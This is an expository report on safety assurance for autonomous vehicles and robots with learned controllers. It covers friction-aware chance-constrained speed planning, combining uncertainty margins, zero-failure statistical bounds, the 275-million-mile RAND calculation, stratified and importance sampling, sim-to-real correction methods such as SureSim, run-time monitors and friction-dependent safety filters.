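*Friction-Aware Speed Planning with Gaussian Process Uncertainty and Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, by Karyotakis, Murgovski and colleagues, describes a speed planner with a built-in probability constraint. The planner repeatedly calculates the best accelerations for the next 10 m of road. The same limits could restrict the commands of a learned controller, although this planner is not one.

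The planner models friction along the road as a Gaussian process, so friction at each point has a normal distribution and nearby points tend to have similar values. A camera identifies the surface type, and each type has a lower and an upper friction limit. The mean m is halfway between the limits, and the standard deviation σ is set so that 95% of the distribution lies between them. The planner can increase σ with distance, because the road far ahead takes up fewer pixels in the camera image.

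Two conditions then limit the car:

commanded braking ≤ g·(m − z·σ) at every point of the next 10 m

m_W − z·σ_W ≥ (v₀² − v_f²)/2 beyond that

W is the work that friction can do on each kilogram of the car over the remaining distance, with mean m_W and standard deviation σ_W. The car starts that distance at speed v₀, and its target speed is v_f. The second condition requires even a pessimistic estimate of W to be enough to remove the car's surplus kinetic energy per kilogram.

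The team tested the planner in batches of 1,000 simulated runs, using a detailed model of a Volvo EX40. In one scenario the car had 30 m to slow to 5 km/h on damp asphalt, with friction limits of 0.6 and 1.0.

| Prescribed risk | Runs that failed | Friction bound | Speed before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.56 | 57.5 km/h |
| 5% | 3.2% | 0.63 | 59.5 km/h |
| 10% | 6.2% | 0.67 | 60.5 km/h |
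| 50% | 35.3% | 0.80 | 64.5 km/h |

The failure rate follows the prescribed risk but stays below it. At a prescribed risk of 10%, the sampling error of 1,000 runs is about 0.9 percentage points, too small to explain the gap. Karyotakis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the planner's penalties for uncomfortable braking and control effort, which make the car slow down earlier. Cutting the prescribed risk from 10% to 1% reduced the car's speed by only 3 km/h.

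However, the simulated roads came from the same friction model that the planner assumes, and the planner always knew the right type of surface. The runs therefore test the mathematics and the controller, but not whether real roads follow the model. Karyotakis and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the model describes real friction correctly or errs on the cautious side.

In a second scenario, the car followed another on a road that changed from snow to ice, with a prescribed risk of 10%. A run counted as a failure if the following car entered the required standstill gap, even without a collision. The failure rate was 10.8% when the planner assumed that the lead car would brake at the upper friction limit, and 89.7% when it assumed the mean friction. Hiding the road beyond the lead car from the camera changed these figures by less than one percentage point. Both simulated cars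 had the same friction at the same spot, so the runs did not include the harder case of two cars with different tyres.

The team also tested a simpler rule that resembles the RSS formula. When both controllers allowed for brake delay, the simple rule failed in 0.6% of runs and the planner in 7.7%, although the simple rule kept only 1.6 m more distance. Karyotakis and colleagues prefer the planner because its failure rate follows the chosen risk, whereas the simple rule's rate rose tenfold, to 6%, when they raised the risk setting from 10% to 20%. That makes the planner easier to tune, but a reviewer who mainly wants fewer crashes might still choose the simple rule.

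The lower bound can also lengthen stopping distances in emergencies, because the planner never commands harder braking than the bound allows, even in the last few metres. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a bound of 0.67, it would leave about a sixth of the available braking unused. The low value is right for choosing a speed in advance, but once an obstacle is close, a car should brake as hard as the road permits. Karyotakis and colleagues mention commanding more than the limit and letting the anti-lock system find the peak, but did not pursue it.

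### How accurate a friction estimate must be

If a system adjusts its braking to an estimate of road friction, the developer needs to know how large an error the system can tolerate. Ahrenhold, Wielitzka and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Requirements for the Road Friction Coefficient Estimation*, simulated an emergency braking system approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h. The system starts braking later when it estimates higher friction. Injuries stayed light or moderate only if the estimate exceeded the true friction by no more than about 30%.

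This is not a requirement to avoid the crash. In the simple braking formula, a car that starts braking at the last possible moment for its estimate, and overestimates friction by a fraction e, still has a speed of

v·√(e / (1 + e))

when it reaches the obstacle. For e = 0.3 and v = 40 km/h, that is about 19 km/h. Even a 5% overestimate leaves almost 9 km/h, so a developer who wants no contact at all needs a margin on top of an accurate estimate.

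The tolerance is also relative, which makes it strict on slippery roads. A 30% error is 0.24 at a true friction of 0.8 but only 0.03 at 0.1. Koskinen's friction estimates, described earlier, were mostly within 0.2 of the reference. An error of 0.2 meets the requirement only where the true friction is at least about 0.67, which in practice means good asphalt.

In evasive steering, overestimating or underestimating friction can cause a crash. Ahrenhold, Iatropoulos and Henze (2023), in *Accuracy requirements for the road friction coefficient estimation*, simulated a system that swerves around an obstacle without the driver's input. With no adjustment for friction, the car failed the standard avoidance test even on a wet road. They then let the system limit its sideways acceleration according to estimated friction. If the estimate is too high, the tyres slide, and if it is too low, the swerve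 is too gentle and the car may not reach the next lane in time. In an idealised 3.5 m lane change at 15 m/s, the car needs about 20 m of road at µ = 0.8 and 28 m at µ = 0.4. A car that assumes 0.4 on a dry road would therefore swerve too gently to miss an obstacle 24 m ahead, even though it had enough grip to avoid it.

### Failures in the middle of a range

A learned controller that is safe at the lowest and highest friction values may still be unsafe between them. It may choose a different speed for each surface, and nothing guarantees that its speed will change smoothly with friction or be lower on slipperier surfaces. Testing only the two extremes works for a vehicle at a fixed speed, because its stopping distance only gets shorter as friction rises.

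A controller might recognise ice from wheel slip and slow to 7.2 m/s, but otherwise drive at 18.1 m/s. It passes the blind-bend test at both µ = 0.1 and µ = 0.8. On a wet road with µ = 0.4, gentle driving produces too little slip for the controller to detect the reduced grip, so it reaches the bend at 18.1 m/s and needs about 51 m to stop when only 30 m of road is visible.

Koopman and colleagues found a related flaw in the original RSS formula, which compares only the positions where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the follower has a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the lead car 0.3, with the other values as before. The follower stops in so much less distance that the formula requires no gap between the cars. But the follower is still closing in during its reaction time and the first half second of braking, and without a gap of about 1.2 m it would hit the lead car before stopping. Koopman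 and colleagues add a second condition, which checks for a collision at the moment when both cars have the same speed.

Testing intermediate values can help, but the number of tests grows quickly. Five uncertain parameters have 32 combinations of lowest and highest values, and 100,000 combinations if each parameter is tested at ten values. Even then, the tests can't rule out a narrow failure between two test points unless the developer can show that the controller's behaviour changes only slightly from one to the next. Where its behaviour visibly switches, as between the two speeds above, it makes sense to place most of the tests around the switch.

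### Margins on top of margins

In a large project, several teams may each add a margin to the same quantity. Suppose a developer estimates the friction on a wet road at 0.5, and four teams each divide it by 1.5 to allow for estimator error, worn tyres, weak brakes and a change in the weather. The result is 0.5/1.5⁴, or about 0.1, which is typical of ice, so the vehicle has to take the blind bend at about half the speed.

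There is a respectable argument for trimming. Four independent errors will seldom all be at their worst together. If they are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, and each factor covers the same share of cases, the combined factor that covers this share is

F_total = F^√(n + n(n − 1)·r)

where n is the number of margins and r is the correlation between any two errors.

| Correlation between the four errors | Combined factor | Assumed µ | Speed at the bend |
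|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 10.4 m/s |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 8.4 m/s |
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.10 | 7.2 m/s |

Assuming that the errors are independent lets the vehicle drive more than 3 m/s faster than applying every margin in full, but that assumption is weak. Koopman and colleagues list wet brakes, cold tyres and an icy road among the things that can reduce braking, and one freezing, rainy morning can produce all three. If each error exceeds its margin in 5% of cases, all four will do so together about once in 160,000 cases if they are independent, but it could be close to once in 20 if cold rain causes all of them.

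The National Academies committee illustrates the same problem with two populations of devices. In one, 90% of the devices work. In the other, nobody knows the exact properties of the devices' material, so there is a 90% chance that all of them work and a 10% chance that none do. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99% in the first population but leaves it at 90% in the second. This is one reason Pilch and Trucano (2006), in *Ideas underlying quantification of margins and uncertainties(QMU)*, insist on keeping random variation separate from lack of knowledge.

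A safer way to trim margins is to divide a total risk among the parameters. If the developer accepts a risk of 1% and allots 0.25% to each of four parameters, the chance that any parameter falls outside its bound is at most 1%, whether or not the violations share a cause. Groß and colleagues point out that a fixed division is needlessly conservative, because in some situations one parameter does not need its share while another exceeds its own. They suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying a single limit to the result. This requires a model of how the uncertainties depend on one another, which they list as an open problem.

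### The dispute over conservatism

Critics of worst-case values argue that they produce machines nobody wants. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a car that had to guarantee never to hit the vehicle ahead, anywhere in the world, would have to assume that every lead vehicle brakes like a race car. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues give a required following distance of 727 m if the follower might be on ice and the lead car's braking has no upper limit. In summer, other drivers would keep pulling into a gap that long. The required distance is about 40 m if the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more and the lead car at no more than 1 g.

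Better information allows smaller margins. Groß and colleagues simulated two commercial vehicles driving in convoy at 60 to 80 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.1 s. When the lead vehicle was assumed to have the highest possible friction coefficient, 1.1, the vehicles needed an average following distance of 14.7 m. Updating friction estimates during the drive reduced this to 10.4 m. With a reaction time of 0.8 s, closer to a human driver's, the reduction was also 4.3 m, but that was only 13% of the distance.

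Defenders of conservative values can reply that all of those metres depend on evidence the worst case does not need. Groß and colleagues allowed a chance of one in 100,000 or one in a million that the friction value was too low, and calculated it from a normal distribution with an assumed spread. Most roads lack the measurements needed to check probabilities that small. The consequences of error are also unequal. A gap that is 4 m too long slightly reduces road capacity every day, while one that is 4 m too short may cause a crash in the rare case when the full gap is needed.

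Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded while its subsidiary Mobileye was promoting RSS, argue that overly cautious values make a vehicle's driving timid and annoying. They also argue that feeding probability distributions through the RSS formula gives up much of the benefit of a proof, and that setting a "worst case" that is only probably true hides the uncertainty. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "possible ice", each with its own strict bounds. Within a region, the developer can prove that the following distance is sufficient, but it remains uncertain whether the vehicle has chosen the right region.

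For friction, answering that question is easier than estimating µ, since a thermometer and a weather report can rule out ice on most days. On the delivery route, the developer could use the ice bound of 0.05 whenever the road might be near freezing, and the bound of 0.27 from the wet-weather tests on other days. The vehicle would then take the bend at 5.2 m/s on some winter mornings and at 11.4 m/s for the rest of the year. Spilt diesel could still bring friction below 0.27 on a warm day.

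## Estimating the failure rate from simulation and hardware trials

Unlike the speed limits for the blind bend, the rate at which a learned controller fails on a whole route can't be calculated from a formula, because the network may brake late or misjudge a turn for reasons nobody can find by inspecting it. Developers therefore run the controller many times, mostly in simulation, and count the failures. The count is evidence about the real machine only if the runs resemble real use.

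### What a clean record proves

The rule behind the 59 braking tests also limits a failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to a small number δ gives a bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ:

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N)

If N runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate p at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is about 3/N, or about 0.1% for 3,000 runs. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%.

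The confidence level applies to a single test planned in advance. A controller that fails in 0.1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the developer adjusts the controller after each unsuccessful batch without lowering its failure rate, then tests it again, the chance of at least one failure-free batch passes 50% at the fourteenth batch. A reviewer who sees only the last batch can't tell this controller from a good one, so the evidence should include the earlier batches.

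### 275 million miles

The same formula produced the best-known number in the debate over driverless cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as one run, matching that rate at 95% confidence takes

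N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. And this is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate as high as the human one to within 20%, a fleet would have to record 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. Two aerospace papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, had presented the idea almost 25 years earlier. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that Kalra and Paddock mention neither.

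Waymo's cars have now nearly covered that distance. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them in the previous three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 81% fewer per mile in a separate study of 50 million miles. Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

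These miles also come from successive software versions. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replying on the same mailing list, calls the RAND calculation dated and objects that every software update potentially invalidates earlier experience. At 50 million miles a quarter, a version that lasted one week would cover about 3.8 million. That is roughly the distance it would have to drive without a reported injury to show that it matches the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, but only about a seventieth of the distance needed for deaths. Treating each update as an entirely new system is the extreme position, since most updates presumably leave most of the driving behaviour unchanged, but counting the old miles towards the new version still requires an argument that they apply.

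Koopman also objects that the human crash rate varies with many factors, so a company can pick a flattering baseline, for example by comparing its own driving in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones. He adds that net crash rates can hide concentrations of risk. IIHS president David Harkey says in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

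Waymo's miles provide little evidence about friction on packed snow or ice because they come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snow is rare.

### When the simulated mix is wrong

A failure rate is an average over some mix of conditions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, define it for image classifiers as

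λ = ∫ fail(x) · Op(x) dx

Here fail(x) is 1 if input x causes an error and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density of x in actual use. Ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set represents this profile, but according to the paper, it rarely does. For a walking or driving controller, x includes ground friction, and the simulator's friction range, however the developer chose it, stands in for Op(x).

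Suppose a controller fails in 5% of runs on slippery ground and 0.01% of runs elsewhere, and the simulation contains too little slippery ground:

| | Failure rate | Share of simulated runs | Share of real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery ground | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Other ground | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.06% | 0.51% |

The true rate is about 8.5 times the simulated one, even though the simulator is exactly right about each type of ground. In 3,000 simulated runs, the developer would expect 1.8 failures and have a one-in-six chance of seeing none. If none occurred, the developer would report an upper bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence. That bound would be correct for the simulator, but the real rate is about five times the bound. More runs would only bring the estimate closer to the simulated rate of 0.06%.

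If no condition is more than k times as common in reality as in the simulation, and the simulated failure rate within each condition is right, the true overall failure rate is at most k times the simulated one. In the example, k is 10. If the simulation leaves out a condition that occurs in reality, k is infinite, and a simulation with no failures gives no bound on the true rate.

A developer who doesn't know how common slippery ground is can report the two failure rates separately. The overall rate is then

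0.01% + 4.99% × (share of slippery ground)

which stays below a target of 0.1% only if slippery ground makes up less than about 1.8% of runs. That is a premise about the place of use, and a season of weather records might go a long way towards checking it. The 5% would still depend on how well the simulator models a slippery floor.

### Putting the runs where failures happen

Drawing conditions at random in their real proportions is inefficient because most runs test ground where the controller almost never fails. Stratified testing fixes the number of runs in each condition, then weights the results by each condition's real share. With 3,000 runs, half on slippery ground and half elsewhere, the developer would expect about 75 failures on slippery ground and probably none elsewhere. The estimate would still be about 0.51%, but its standard error would be 0.06 percentage points, compared with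 0.13 for 3,000 random draws. Random sampling would need more than four times as many runs to match the stratified test.

Importance sampling does the same for parameters that vary continuously. The developer draws friction values from a distribution r(µ) that favours dangerous ones, then corrects for this by weighting each run:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ fail(µᵢ) · q(µᵢ)/r(µᵢ)

where q is the distribution expected in use. If a value is five times as common in the test as in reality, a failure there counts for one fifth. Researchers have used the method to estimate the safety of a complete self-driving system in simulation. It can go badly wrong if r neglects a region that turns out to matter. Had the developer in the example drawn slippery ground in 99% of runs, each run elsewhere would have carried a weight of 90, and one failure among those 30 runs would have added 3 percentage points to the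 estimate.

Both methods are forms of rare-event testing, which is meant to measure small failure rates without millions of runs. Both still require q. A developer can also use falsification, in which software searches for conditions that make the controller fail. This finds faults quickly, but the share of these tests that fail is not a failure rate, because the cases were chosen deliberately.

Sequential testing saves runs by letting the tester stop early. The tester has to fix the rules beforehand, because anyone who continues until 3,000 runs in a row are clean will get there eventually, whatever the failure rate. To show that the failure rate p is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, one valid plan is to pass the controller if the first 3,700 or so runs are all clean. If exactly one fails, the tester continues to about 5,600 runs in total and passes the controller if no other run fails. A controller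 with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass by each route at most 2.5% of the time, so its total chance of passing is at most 5%.

### Simulation-gap functions

All of these methods take the simulator's physics as given. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, instead try to put a guaranteed limit on a modelling error. They start from a simple mathematical model f, which predicts a robot's next state from its present state x and command u, and compare it with a detailed simulator that includes random disturbances w. A simulation-gap function γ satisfies

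| average over w of f_sim(x, u, w) − f(x, u) | ≤ γ(x, u)

for every component of the state. An engineer can then design a controller on the simple model while treating γ as a disturbance of known maximum size. The method has these steps:

1. Choose sample states so densely that every possible state lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. From each sample state, apply every allowed command for one time step, once in the model and 1,000 times in the simulator, and average the simulator's results.
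3. Fit a simple function, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the observed differences, with an allowance for the error of averaging.
4. Add L·ε to cover the states between the samples, and a further allowance for averaging error there.

The constant L limits how steeply the predictions can change from one state to the next. Predictions with such a limit are called Lipschitz continuous. If L is 2 and ε is 0.01, the gap at any state within 0.01 of a sample can be at most 0.02 larger than at the sample. Assuming this limit exists is reasonable for a wheeled robot on an even floor. At the edge of an ice patch, though, grip changes abruptly with a small change in position, so L may be very large or may not exist. The team estimates L from samples, which can miss such an edge. An earlier variant, *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), uses a neural network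 for γ and needs the same kind of assumption.

None of the samples comes from a real robot, although the paper's title includes "sim-to-real". The model ran in MATLAB, and the simulators were Gazebo, for a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot, and PyBullet, for a pendulum. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely approximates reality, and leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work. Extending the method to hardware would be laborious because a program can return a simulated robot to exactly the same state 1,000 times, but nobody can do that with a real one.

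In simulation, a TurtleBot controller built on the team's previous gap function, which did not account for randomness, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new method's controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same point. By the zero-failure bound, its collision rate from that point in the simulator is at most 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

The theorem's probability is lower, 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for the pendulum, and it applies only to the expected trajectory, the average over many runs. That average can be safe even when many individual runs are unsafe. For example, if half of a vehicle's runs stop after 20 m and half after 36 m, the average stopping distance is 28 m, which is within a 30 m limit even though half the runs exceed it.

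The 95.95% figure also needs checking. The proof bounds the averaging error for one state and command at a time, but the bound has to hold at the same time for all the states a drive passes through. Also, putting the printed variance bounds for the TurtleBot into the paper's own formula gives only about 57%. A misprint may explain the difference, but a reviewer would have to ask whether it does.

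### Verified operating regions

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses the zero-failure idea during training to find the starting states from which a controller is safe. The experiments used a cartpole, which is a cart that balances a pole by moving along a rail, and a quadrotor, which is a drone with four rotors. The cartpole's state has four components (position, angle and their speeds), and the quadrotor's has twelve.

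The method begins with a small ellipsoidal region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe if the robot follows a linear model. It trains a neural controller on a few representative starting states from this region, then tests it on new random ones. If any test run breaks a safety limit or earns much less reward than the controller achieved in training, the method adds that run's starting state to the training set and resumes training. Once a round of tests produces no such run, the method lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid and repeats the process. If training then fails to produce a controller that passes, the method returns to the last region where one passed and tries another axis.

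The final certificate gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios drawn from the final region violate a safety limit or fall short on reward. By the earlier formula, this requires at least 459 scenarios with no failures. Curcio and colleagues correctly restart the test from scratch after every failure, but the retesting problem remains. If 20 successive controllers all had failure rates just above 1%, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 18%.

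The final regions were 6.14 times the size of the initial ones for the cartpole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. If both figures are volumes, as the method's stated objective implies, the axes grew by about 57% on average in each case (1.57⁴ ≈ 6 and 1.57¹² ≈ 224), and the second figure is larger because the quadrotor's region has 12 dimensions rather than four. The initial region guarantees safety from every start if the linear model is right, while the enlarged one allows up to 1% of runs to fail.

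A violation rate of 1% is high for a controller that runs all day, but none of the four reinforcement-learning controllers the team trained for comparison had a rate that low. In the initial cartpole region, the best broke a limit in 2.55% of scenarios and the worst in 13.66%. All four had converged to similar average rewards, so a developer comparing only their learning curves would have missed the fivefold difference in violation rates.

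The certificate covers only simulated scenarios. For the more robust of the two verified controllers, these included 5% noise on the sensor readings and command noise of 1% of the physical limits. Neither disturbance changes friction or mass, so the guarantee does not cover a cart whose rail has more friction than the simulated one. Curcio and colleagues leave linking the statistical test more closely to real-world guarantees for future work.

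In hardware tests on a cartpole, the robust controller settled within 58 to 85 time steps, or under two seconds, from three starting positions. The linear controller took more than 950 of the 1,000 steps in each trial. The robust controller was about as quick with a powerful fan blowing at the apparatus. A real quadrotor also flew between waypoints in an indoor cage, and in the fan's wind the linear controller failed while both neural controllers completed the course. The fan is a useful test because the simulator had no wind. But these experiments measured settling times and tracking errors, not a failure rate. Six cartpole trials without a failure, one for each starting position with and without the fan, would only show with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than 39% of the time.

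Curcio and colleagues also propose using the size of the verified region to measure readiness for deployment. In support of this, controllers from the first training stage, which had the smallest regions, did worse than the final ones. One first-stage controller failed to balance the real pole, and neither first-stage quadrotor controller completed its course in a more detailed simulator. However, the final controllers had also trained for longer and on harder cases, so the comparison does not show that region size itself predicts success.

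### Correcting simulation with paired trials

Hardware trials can correct a simulator's estimate directly. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a method called SureSim, which combines a few real trials with many simulated ones:

1. Draw a set of test situations at random from those in which the robot will work. For a robot arm, a situation might be a particular object in a particular position.
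2. Build a matching simulated version of each situation and run the controller in all of them.
3. Choose n of the situations at random and run the controller there on hardware too. These are the paired trials.
4. Average the difference between the real and simulated scores over the pairs. This is the correction term, which the authors call the rectifier.
5. Add it to the average score in the remaining N simulations.

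Suppose the controller succeeds in 92% of 2,000 simulations. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds in 80% on hardware and 90% in simulation. The corrected estimate is

0.92 + (0.80 − 0.90) = 0.82

The estimated score is slightly above the hardware result because the 60 situations were harder than average, at least in simulation, where the controller scored 0.90 on them and 0.92 on the rest.

The benefit of the simulations lies in a narrower confidence interval, and its size depends on how often simulation and hardware agree. Let the 60 pairs turn out like this:

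| | Success in simulation | Failure in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Success on hardware | 47 | 1 |
| Failure on hardware | 7 | 5 |

The two results differ in only eight pairs, so the differences vary less than the hardware results. With a normal approximation, the 90% interval is 0.82 ± 0.075, compared with 0.80 ± 0.085 for the hardware trials alone. Getting the narrower interval without simulation would take about 77 hardware trials, so the method saves about 17 trials, or 22%. Another million simulations would hardly narrow the interval further, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 pairs.

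SureSim computes its interval with a betting algorithm instead of the normal approximation, which can fail in small samples. The algorithm bets against each candidate value of the true average. If the candidate is correct, no betting strategy can expect to profit, so the algorithm rejects candidates against which its bets would have won a lot. The remaining values form the interval, which is valid for any number of trials as long as the score has known limits, such as 0 and 1.

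*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which adapts the method to fine manipulation, computes one interval for the correction and another for the simulation average, then adds them. It gives about 90% of the permitted error to the correction because hardware trials are scarce, while simulations are easy to run in large numbers.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They tested whether a controller trained to put a tomato on a plate could do the same with other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, and the method saved over 25% of the hardware trials. For a second controller, based on a general-purpose robot model called π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%.

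The team then left out the starting position from which the second controller did worst, leaving three. The correlation dropped to about −0.05, and SureSim did no better than hardware trials alone. Evidently the earlier correlation came mostly from the simulator correctly predicting that this position was difficult. Among the other three, its scores did not predict which objects would cause trouble. In such a case the difference between real and simulated scores varies more than the real scores do, so the correction adds noise. A developer can check for this in the first few dozen pairs before running a large simulation campaign.

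The guarantee requires the paired and the simulated situations to come from the same distribution. The experiment met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a public library of 3D models, filtered for resemblance to the real ones. Badithela and colleagues note that no large collection of real objects with matching models exists yet. They checked how often the intervals contained the true average by using one simulator setting in place of reality. The two settings differed in lighting and their results had a correlation of about 0.97, which is a much easier case than real friction.

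SureSim is also better suited to measuring performance than to ruling out rare accidents. If all 60 pairs succeed both in simulation and on hardware, the correction is zero, but the real failure rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. Simulation cannot lower that figure much, since the real machine may fail in ways that the simulator never shows. In the robot-arm comparison in *MANIGUARD*, success rates in simulation and on hardware were closely correlated, but safety violations were hardly correlated. This is another reason not to expect the 20 to 25% saving when the score is an accident count.

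### What hardware trials miss

Hardware trials on dry floors correct the simulator's estimate only for dry floors. Suppose SureSim gives a success rate of 0.82 from trials in a dry hall, and 30% of the floors in actual use are wet. Without wet-floor trials, the success rate on wet floors could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.57 (0.7 × 0.82) to 0.87, even before sampling error. No statistical method can narrow this range without a further assumption, such as that the simulator is as accurate on wet floors as on dry ones. Ten wet-floor trials would narrow the range more than any number of additional dry-floor trials.

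Hardware trials usually take place where it is convenient, often indoors, in daylight and with someone standing by to catch the robot. The statistical estimate of the failure rate, however, relies on test situations being drawn at random from actual use. This mismatch is easy to overlook because hardware results look like the strongest evidence available. For wet floors, stratified testing solves the problem if the developer can list the relevant conditions and test under them. Testing on ice may not be possible in July, in which case the release has to exclude ice or rely on an unvalidated assumption about it.

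Whether a robot overheats depends on how long the trial lasts. With its ordinary controller, the Go2 walked for 19 minutes carrying a 5 kg load before its motors overheated. If a developer had run 100 ten-minute trials, letting the motors cool in between, every trial would probably have succeeded. The zero-failure bound would then have put the failure rate below 3% per trial at 95% confidence. That would be correct for ten-minute walks, but the same robot with the same load would overheat on nearly every half-hour patrol. Developers can avoid this error by running fewer, longer trials, each at least as long as the planned patrol.

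## Run-time protections when a premise turns out false

A developer who can't test a vehicle on ice in summer may still want to release it before winter. One option is to release it on the premise that the road has enough grip and add a run-time monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a premise or safety limit still holds. This works only if the monitor raises an alarm while the vehicle can still reach a safe state.

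*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a protection of this kind for a walking humanoid robot. It has these parts:

1. A monitored quantity. A learned function predicts from the robot's current state whether it is heading for a fall it can't recover from, and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. A threshold. The limit is −0.2 for the prediction, where higher values are worse, and 0.2 for the uncertainty.
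3. A decision rule. If either value exceeds its limit, the software switches controllers.
4. A fallback controller, in this case a policy trained to keep the robot balanced.
5. A state from which the fallback still works. The switch has to happen while the balancing policy can still catch the robot.

The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. Under the hardest pushes, its confident predictions of a fall came an average of 0.58 s before the torso hit the ground, which might be enough time to soften the fall. The hardware test, on a Unitree G1 humanoid, was only qualitative.

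A Simplex architecture pairs an uncertified controller with a trusted fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes its main trade-off. During operation, software can use current conditions to calculate the region where the fallback still works, but this is demanding for small on-board computers. Calculating the region in advance avoids that load, but the result has to cover every condition, so the fallback takes over more often than necessary.

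### The safe set and how friction shrinks it

A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the motors and overrides commands that would lead to danger. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) starts from a standard definition of when the filter must act. Let l(x) be the margin to the nearest limit in state x, such as the height above the floor. V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will have from then on if the filter responds as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as the model allows. The safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0. The learned controller may do anything while V(x) is positive, and the filter's safe controller takes over when V(x) reaches zero.

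For a vehicle at speed v and distance s from a stationary obstacle, the best response is full braking. Ignoring reaction time,

V = s − v²/(2µg)

At a distance of 20 m, the highest speed in the safe set depends on friction as follows:

| Peak friction µ | Highest safe speed 20 m from the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17.7 m/s |
| 0.3 | 10.8 m/s |
| 0.1 | 6.3 m/s |

A filter that assumes a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.8 lets the vehicle approach at up to 17.7 m/s and then brakes fully. If µ is actually 0.3, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The filter gives the learned controller as much freedom as the model permits, so the vehicle has no spare stopping distance if the model is wrong.

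*Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026) measured this effect for a self-balancing wheel moving near a person. A design that ignored friction braked too late. In 68.5% of the states where it was heading towards the person, a more robust design could not have relied on its backup. The robust design entered the forbidden zone around the person, or left the arena, in only 1.8% of runs.

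A filter can still work when the error is smaller. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) trained a filter on data with µ = 1.0 and then lowered only the true friction. At µ = 0.70 and 4 m/s, the vehicle was unsafe on one of 16 obstacle layouts with the filter and on seven without it. With so few layouts, the difference could be chance (p = 0.07), and 0.70 is good grip for winter.

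### Noticing that the model is wrong

Fisac and colleagues added a check on the model itself. Their filter compares the acceleration that the model predicts with the acceleration that sensors measure. The difference, d, is the model error, and the safe set is valid only if d stays within an assumed range. A Gaussian process, the statistical model that the friction-aware speed planner also used, estimates d in each state from the measurements so far. The filter then calculates

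λ(x) = probability that d lies within the assumed range in state x, given all measurements

and the learned controller keeps control only while V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀.

Suppose d initially has a 95% probability of lying in the assumed range of ±2 m/s². New measurements then shift the estimate of d from 0 to 1.5 m/s² without changing its spread. The probability that d lies in the range falls to about 69%, which is below a threshold of λ₀ = 80%, so the safe controller takes over even though d is probably still in the range. A threshold close to 95% would cause many false alarms, and a much lower one would delay the response.

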